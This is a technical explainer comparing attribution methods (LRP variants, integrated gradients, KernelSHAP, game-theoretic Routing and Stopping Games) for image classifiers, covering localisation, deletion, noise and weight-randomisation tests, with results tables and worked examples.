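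This advice rests on the requirement that an explanation of a linear model should recover its weights. That makes sense if the goal is to learn how the model responds to changes in its inputs. Dividing up an output requires the weights multiplied by the inputs, so the usual version of integrated gradients is the right one for that purpose.

A question about one specific change may not need an attribution. If a bank wants to know whether a loan applicant would have been accepted with a higher income, it can enter the higher income and run the model again.

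## Testing explanations against object masks, pixel deletion, noise and randomised weights

Rerunning a model can answer a question about one or two inputs, but a photograph has tens of thousands of inputs. Researchers therefore test attribution methods for image classifiers on hundreds of images. Because they have no correct attributions to compare against, they check whether the attribution map matches the object's outline, whether deleting the highest-scoring pixels changes the output, whether the map stays stable under noise, and whether it changes when random numbers replace the network's weights.

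### What each test can detect

For a mask test, someone first marks the pixels that belong to the object. Attribution localisation is the share of the total relevance, ignoring signs, that falls inside this mask. The pointing game counts a hit if the highest-scoring pixel lies inside it. Suppose that x1 in the example network were a pixel on the object and x2 a pixel in the background. At (2, 2), the localisation scores would be:

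| Method | x1, x2 | Localisation |
|---|---|---|
| αβ-LRP, α = 1, β = 0 | 6, 0 | 1.00 |
| Shapley values from (0, 0) | 9, −3 | 0.75 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | 11, −5 | 0.69 |
| Gradient times input | 10, −6 | 0.63 |
| αβ-LRP, α = 2, β = 1 | 18, −18 | 0.50 |

The method with the perfect score assigns x2 an attribution of zero, although replacing x2 with 0 would double the output. An object mask marks where a person expects the evidence to be, so an accurate attribution map scores badly if the classifier relies on the background.

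A deletion test replaces the highest-scoring pixels first and records how fast the output for the class falls. It uses the network's output instead of an object mask, so it tests more directly whether a map describes the model. In the example, replacing x1 with 0 lowers the output from 6 to 0, while replacing x2 first raises it to 12. The score depends only on the order of the pixels, so the first four methods in the table, which all rank x1 above x2, would get the same score despite their different numbers. The test also needs a replacement value, so it has the same baseline problem as Shapley values, and a partly deleted photograph may be unlike anything the network saw in training.

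A noise test adds small random changes to the image and measures how much the map changes. A method that returned the same map for every image would get a perfect score. That method would fail a randomisation test, which compares the maps of a trained network with those of a copy that has random weights. If the two maps are nearly the same, the method can't depend much on what the network learned. However, a method that returned random numbers would pass, so passing doesn't show that a method is good.

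### The games on three image classifiers

*Playing the Network Backward* applies all four tests to the transformer ViT-B/16 and the convolutional networks VGG-16 and ResNet-50. The images come from 50 classes of ImageNet-S, a dataset with pixel-accurate masks. The search for settings covered 2,021 configurations and used 50 validation images, one per class. The final scores come from 565 other images. Each method with adjustable settings has one version tuned for localisation and one tuned for deletion.

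These are the results for ViT-B/16, with every adjustable method tuned for localisation except the exact version of αβ-LRP:

| Method | Localisation | Pointing game | Top 1,000 pixels on object | Class score during deletion | Largest change under noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.411 | 0.361 | 0.386 | 8.08 | 1.290 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.458 | 0.513 | 0.498 | 7.93 | 1.090 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.565 | 0.961 | 0.823 | 7.50 | 0.897 |
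| LRP-γ | 0.644 | 0.873 | 0.816 | 6.64 | 0.300 |
| AttnLRP | 0.644 | 0.855 | 0.809 | 6.43 | 0.456 |
| Exact αβ-LRP (α = 2, β = 1) | 0.509 | 0.724 | 0.699 | 6.97 | 0.166 |
| Tuned Routing Game | 0.711 | 0.825 | 0.788 | 7.48 | 0.729 |
| Tuned Routing Game, averaged over 50 transformed images | 0.698 | 0.855 | 0.836 | 7.80 | 0.441 |

Higher is better in the first three score columns, and lower is better in the last two. The deletion column gives the average class score over the first 20% of the deletion, with deleted pixels replaced by the image's mean colour. The noise column gives the largest change in the map over 50 noisy copies of the image, relative to the size of the original map. LRP-γ is a relevance rule that gives extra weight to positive connections.

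The tuned Routing Game puts 71.1% of its relevance on the object, significantly more than any baseline. But the exact version, which the recovery theorem covers, puts only 51% there, less than KernelSHAP. The tuned version's lead therefore comes from its departures from αβ-LRP, mostly the temperature. Raising the temperature from 0.4 to 1, with the other tuned settings unchanged, lowers the share to 46.1%. Switching off risk aversion in the attention blocks lowers it only to 67.1%, and replacing the frozen attention with an ordinary gradient lowers it to 62.4%.

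Tuning for localisation makes the other scores worse. The largest change in the map under noise rises from 17% to 73% of the map's original size. The class score during deletion rises from 6.97 to 7.48, so the map is worse at finding the pixels the output depends on. When both methods are tuned for deletion, the Routing Game scores 6.78 and AttnLRP scores 6.12, where lower is better. The low temperature helps the map match the object masks but can hide evidence in the background.

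The search was also uneven, trying 672 configurations of the Routing Game on ViT-B/16 but only 15 of LRP-γ and 11 of AttnLRP. Using separate test images prevents a lucky validation score from counting, but a larger search is still more likely to find a good setting. The averaged version of the game weakens this objection because it reached 0.698 with only 16 configurations.

KernelSHAP's lead in the pointing game depends partly on how the test handles ties. Its maps give every pixel in a superpixel the same value, so about 1,000 pixels typically tie for the maximum, and the test counts a hit if any of them lies on the object. If we draw one of these pixels at random instead, KernelSHAP's score falls from 0.961 to 0.833. LRP-γ, whose maximum is usually a single pixel, stays at 0.873 and takes the lead.

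In the abstract of the first version of *A Game Theoretic Attribution Framework*, Zimmermann, Berend and colleagues (2026) reported that a selected version of the game outperformed earlier transformer-specific methods on every localisation measure, but the revised paper claims a lead only on attribution localisation. In the revised paper's pointing-game test, TIBAV, an attention-based method for transformers, scores 0.878, higher than both tuned versions of the game.

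Integrated gradients does little better than the plain gradient on ViT-B/16. One possible reason is that the attributions divide the change in output from a black baseline image, while the deletion test replaces pixels with the mean colour. This mismatch cannot explain the low localisation score, which involves no deletion, but an even division of the output over an image need not follow the outline of an object.

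### Other networks and another dataset

On the convolutional networks, the exact version of αβ-LRP already does well and tuning adds less:

| Network | Integrated gradients | Best baseline | Exact αβ-LRP | Tuned Routing Game | Change under noise, exact and tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.458 | 0.644 | 0.509 | 0.711 | 0.166, 0.729 |
| VGG-16 | 0.550 | 0.613 | 0.619 | 0.685 | 0.551, 1.349 |
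| ResNet-50 | 0.510 | 0.711 | 0.693 | 0.719 | 0.708, 0.798 |

The first four columns of scores show localisation, and the baselines are the versions tuned for it. The margin on ResNet-50 is small but statistically significant. On VGG-16 the best baseline is LRP-ε, the basic LRP rule with a stabiliser. The version of LRP-ε tuned for deletion scores higher on this measure, at 0.639, than the one in the table, because tuning for localisation combined this measure with two others. LRP rules score best in the deletion tests on both networks. A risk-averse version of the Stopping Game is the most stable method under noise on VGG-16, with a largest change of 0.278.

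Settings chosen on 50 images might suit only those classes, so *Playing the Network Backward* also tests ViT-B/16 on 2,743 examples from Pascal VOC, which also has object masks. The Routing Game keeps its old settings, while the baselines' settings are searched again on the new data. The Routing Game still leads on localisation, with 0.459 against 0.413 for TIBAV. Integrated gradients scores 0.292, about the same as the plain gradient. KernelSHAP again leads the pointing game, and AttnLRP again leads the deletion test. The localisation lead holds on new images, but the network is the same and the masks still mark objects, so the result doesn't show that the settings suit other tasks.

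All these scores discard the signs of the attributions. The maps (18, −18) and (18, 18) would get identical results, although x2 opposes the output in the first and supports it in the second. The benchmark therefore doesn't test the main thing that a second player adds to the game, which is the separation of support from opposition.

### Replacing the weights with random numbers

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two randomisation tests. One replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, usually layer by layer from the output towards the input, and compares the saliency maps before and after. The other shuffles the training labels and trains a new network until it has memorised more than 95% of them. This network has learned no real connection between images and labels, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on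 the correct labels.

The plain gradient passed both tests, as did Grad-CAM, which combines the feature maps of the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, which works like the gradient but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU on the way back, failed. Its maps stayed almost unchanged however many layers Adebayo and colleagues randomised, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. People may find such maps convincing because the edges of an object look like an explanation.

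With integrated gradients and gradient times input, a bird remained visible in the attribution maps after several blocks of layers had been given random weights. The ranking of pixels by absolute score also stayed similar, but the correlation between signed scores fell to zero almost immediately. This happens because both methods multiply by the input. If a linear model has inputs of 10 and 0.1, random weights of −0.5 and 2 give attributions of −5 and 0.2. The larger input still has the larger attribution in absolute terms, but the sign of that attribution depends on the random weight.

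Whether these methods pass therefore depends on whether the comparison keeps the signs. *Playing the Network Backward* ignores them when it measures the rank correlation between the maps of each trained network and its randomised copy:

| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.013 | 0.148 | −0.003 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.207 | 0.277 | 0.272 |
| LRP-γ | 0.092 | 0.254 | 0.027 |
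| Exact αβ-LRP | 0.299 | 0.217 | 0.454 |
| Tuned Routing Game | 0.284 | 0.180 | 0.450 |

A correlation near zero means that the map responded to the randomised weights. On ViT-B/16, exact αβ-LRP has the highest correlation of any method in the study, and tuning the game barely lowers it. Part of the similarity may come from weights that are never randomised, since the transformer keeps its trained normalisation layers, embeddings, and query, key and value projections. But LRP-γ scored only 0.027 on the same partly trained copy, so the choice of rule must matter too.

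### Why relevance can ignore the last layers

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, give a mathematical reason for such failures. With α = 1 and β = 0, each layer divides relevance into non-negative shares among the neurons of the layer before it. Repeating this division mixes the relevance until the result hardly depends on where it started.

Suppose every layer has two neurons, and each neuron passes 60% of its relevance to the neuron directly before it and 40% to the other. We explain one output by starting with all the relevance on the left neuron, and a different output by starting on the right:

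| Layers passed | Share on the left, starting left | Share on the left, starting right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 50.4% | 49.6% |
| 5 | 50.02% | 49.98% |

After five layers, the two outputs have practically the same explanation. The product of the layers' matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector. The last layers then affect only the scale or sign of the map, although they determine which class the network predicts. On VGG-16, Sixt and colleagues found almost no difference between the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" in the same picture.

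Negative relevance slows this mixing. Suppose the opposing contributions in the small example split 40% to the neuron directly before and 60% to the other. With α = 2 and β = 1, the left neuron passes 2·0.6 − 0.4 = 0.8 of its relevance straight back and 2·0.4 − 0.6 = 0.2 across. The difference between the two explanations shrinks by 40% per layer instead of 80%, so it lasts longer but still disappears. With α = 5 and β = 4, the difference would grow by 80% per layer.

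In the experiments, maps with α = 2 and β = 1 still converged on VGG-16 and ResNet-50. Large enough values of α and β prevented convergence but made the maps noisy, and on ResNet-50 the maps still converged considerably at α = 5. The gradient does not converge this way. DeepLIFT was the only modified backward method in the study that passed, because its rule lets positive and negative relevance influence each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed that interaction, its maps converged too.

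### Objections to the randomisation test

Several of the researchers who developed layer-wise relevance propagation have criticised the test. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, argue that explanations can remain similar because randomising from the output downwards leaves much of the computation intact. In the example network, new weights into f would not change h1 = 4 or h2 = 2. With random weights of similar size, h1 would usually still contribute more than h2, so an accurate explanation of the new network would resemble the old explanation.

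KernelSHAP shows that a similarity score can mislead. It uses only the network's outputs, so it can't be insensitive to the weights in the way guided backpropagation is. Yet on ViT-B/16, its maps before and after randomisation have a correlation of 0.867 when compared by local edge direction, because the software draws the superpixels from the image and their borders stay in place whatever the network does. The rank correlation for the same maps is only 0.131.

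The outcome also depends on the data and on how the weights are randomised. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeats the test on images with two objects, only one of which determines the label. A method must highlight the right object for each trained model and produce something different for a random one. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both pass this version, so it gives no reason to prefer either. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) finds that results vary with the randomisation technique. It also suggests that random weights may make a network's function less smooth and its gradients noisier.

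*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes that the maps from modified backward methods represent the information in the input that the network used, rather than a score for each input. This would help explain why such maps have helped find spurious correlations despite failing the test. It would also mean that nobody should read their values as contributions to the output.

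These objections weaken a simple pass-or-fail rule, but they don't justify a map that is the same for the classes "cat" and "dog". Comparing the maps for two classes is a useful additional check because the network and image stay the same and only the class being explained changes.

### Comparing trajectories in one pass

*Playing the Network Backward* applies the randomisation test to trajectories instead of maps. A map adds up all the trajectories that end at each pixel, so two networks can produce similar maps from very different trajectories. The Hellinger distance directly compares the two networks' distributions over trajectories. The sum in its formula, Σ √(p(ζ)·q(ζ)), measures how much the distributions overlap.

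A large network has far too many trajectories to list, but an algorithm can calculate the overlap in one backward pass:

1. Give the starting state an overlap of 1.
2. For each possible move, multiply the overlap of the current state by the square root of the product of the move's two probabilities.
3. Add up the amounts that arrive at each state in the next layer, and repeat until play reaches the inputs.
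4. Add the overlaps of all final states, including the cemetery state. Subtract the total from 1 and take the square root.

This works because the probability of a trajectory is the product of the probabilities of its moves, and the square root of a product is the product of the square roots. The computation time is proportional to the number of connections.

We can compare the example network's Stopping Game at (2, 2) with the one at (0.5, 0.5), where the gate of h2 is closed and the output is 2. The moves from f have the same probabilities in both games, so h1+ receives an overlap of 2/3 and h2− receives 1/3. From h1+, the overlap continues to x1+ (1/2) and x2− (1/6). At h2−, Min continues in one game and stops in the other, so no move has a positive probability in both and the overlap of 1/3 is lost. The total overlap is 2/3 and the distance is about 0.58. The distance between (2, 2) and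 (1, 0) is the same, because (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 0) open the same gates.

The same pass can show where the games disagree. For each final state, we average its two probabilities and subtract its overlap. The results add up to the squared distance, here 1/3:

| Final state | Probability at (2, 2) | Probability at (0.5, 0.5) | Overlap | Share of the squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1+ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
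| x1− | 1/6 | 0 | 0 | 1/12 |
| x2− | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/12 |
| play stopped | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/6 |

Half of the squared distance comes from play that stops early. If we condition both distributions on play reaching an input, the distance falls to 0.43.

### Trained and randomised networks

Randomising the weights layer by layer raises the distance from the trained network at the first changed layer. The distance then levels off near the value for two independently randomised networks, which ranges from 0.94 to 1.00 depending on the game and architecture. This value can stay below 1 because two random networks may close some of the same neurons, which stops play in both. Among trajectories that reach an input, the distance rounds to 1.000.

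On ViT-B/16, the trajectories of exact αβ-LRP thus differ almost completely, even though the maps keep a rank correlation of 0.454. The two measurements are nearly unrelated from image to image, with correlations of at most 0.19 in absolute value. The trajectories depend on the weights, but this dependence is partly lost when the map adds them up. *Playing the Network Backward* acknowledges that this doesn't make the map suitable for debugging a model, since the map is still what the user sees.

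A large distance is also almost guaranteed. The paper proves that if each affected neuron is open with a probability of at most ½ after randomisation, the expected overlap among trajectories that reach an input is at most (½)ᴺ for N affected layers. For ten layers this is less than 0.001. The proof relies only on gates being closed, so the bound would be the same whether or not the trained network's explanation was good.

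We can judge the size of these distances by comparing them with distances within one trained network:

| Comparison | VGG-16: Stopping, Routing | ResNet-50: Stopping, Routing | ViT-B/16: Stopping, Routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two images of the same class | 0.513, 1.000 | 0.272, 0.786 | 0.422, 0.789 |
| Two images of different classes | 0.607, 1.000 | 0.268, 0.902 | 0.435, 0.882 |
| Two randomised networks, same image | 0.939, 1.000 | 0.938, 0.973 | 0.958, 0.956 |

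The Stopping Game gives a larger distance for images of different classes on VGG-16, and the Routing Game does so on the other two networks. For both games, the distance also grows steadily with the amount of noise in an image. But in the Routing Game on VGG-16, two images of the same class are already the maximum distance apart, so a distance of 1.000 after randomisation is uninformative.

Depth contributes to this saturation because the overlap shrinks from layer to layer. If each of 16 layers preserved 90% of the overlap, only 19% would remain at the inputs and the distance would be 0.90. Small differences in every layer can therefore make two calculations look completely different.

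### Changes the distance misses and changes it invents

The distance compares where trajectories go and ignores the discounts. If we double both weights into f in the example, the output at (2, 2) rises from 6 to 12 and the gradient doubles. The transition probabilities stay the same, so the distance between the original and modified networks is 0. In the Stopping Game, the distance between two inputs to the example network is also 0 whenever they open the same gates, even if their outputs are very different.

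Other changes have the opposite effect. Suppose we list h2 before h1, moving their weights with them. The function and every attribution stay the same. But the algorithm matches neurons by position, so it now compares the old h1, which play reaches on Max's turn, with the old h2, which play reaches on Min's. The two games have no trajectory in common, and the distance is 1. Two networks trained separately have no shared order of neurons, so a large distance between them may mean only that similar neurons are in different positions. *Playing the Network Backward* notes that a distance that could match such neurons would need a penalty for replacing one neuron with another, and there is no standard choice.

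Rescaling a neuron has a smaller effect. Suppose we multiply the incoming weights and bias of h2 by 4 and divide its outgoing weight by 4. The neuron's output rises from 2 to 8, but it still contributes −2 to f, and the function is the same for every input. However, the weights into f change from 2 and −1 to 2 and −¼, so play in the Stopping Game moves to h1 with probability 8/9 instead of 2/3 and to h2 with probability 1/9 instead of 1/3. The overlap is √(2/3 · 8/9) + √(1/3 · 1/9) = 0.96, so the distance is 0.19.

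The Routing Game avoids this when ε = 0, because its players choose in proportion to contributions, and the rescaling doesn't change those proportions. When ε is positive, the distance is not 0, because the larger contributions into h2 make players less likely to leave the game there. For the Stopping Game, we could first rescale every hidden neuron so that the absolute values of its incoming weights add up to 1. Both versions of the example would then have weights of 8 and −2 into f, and the distance between them would be 0.
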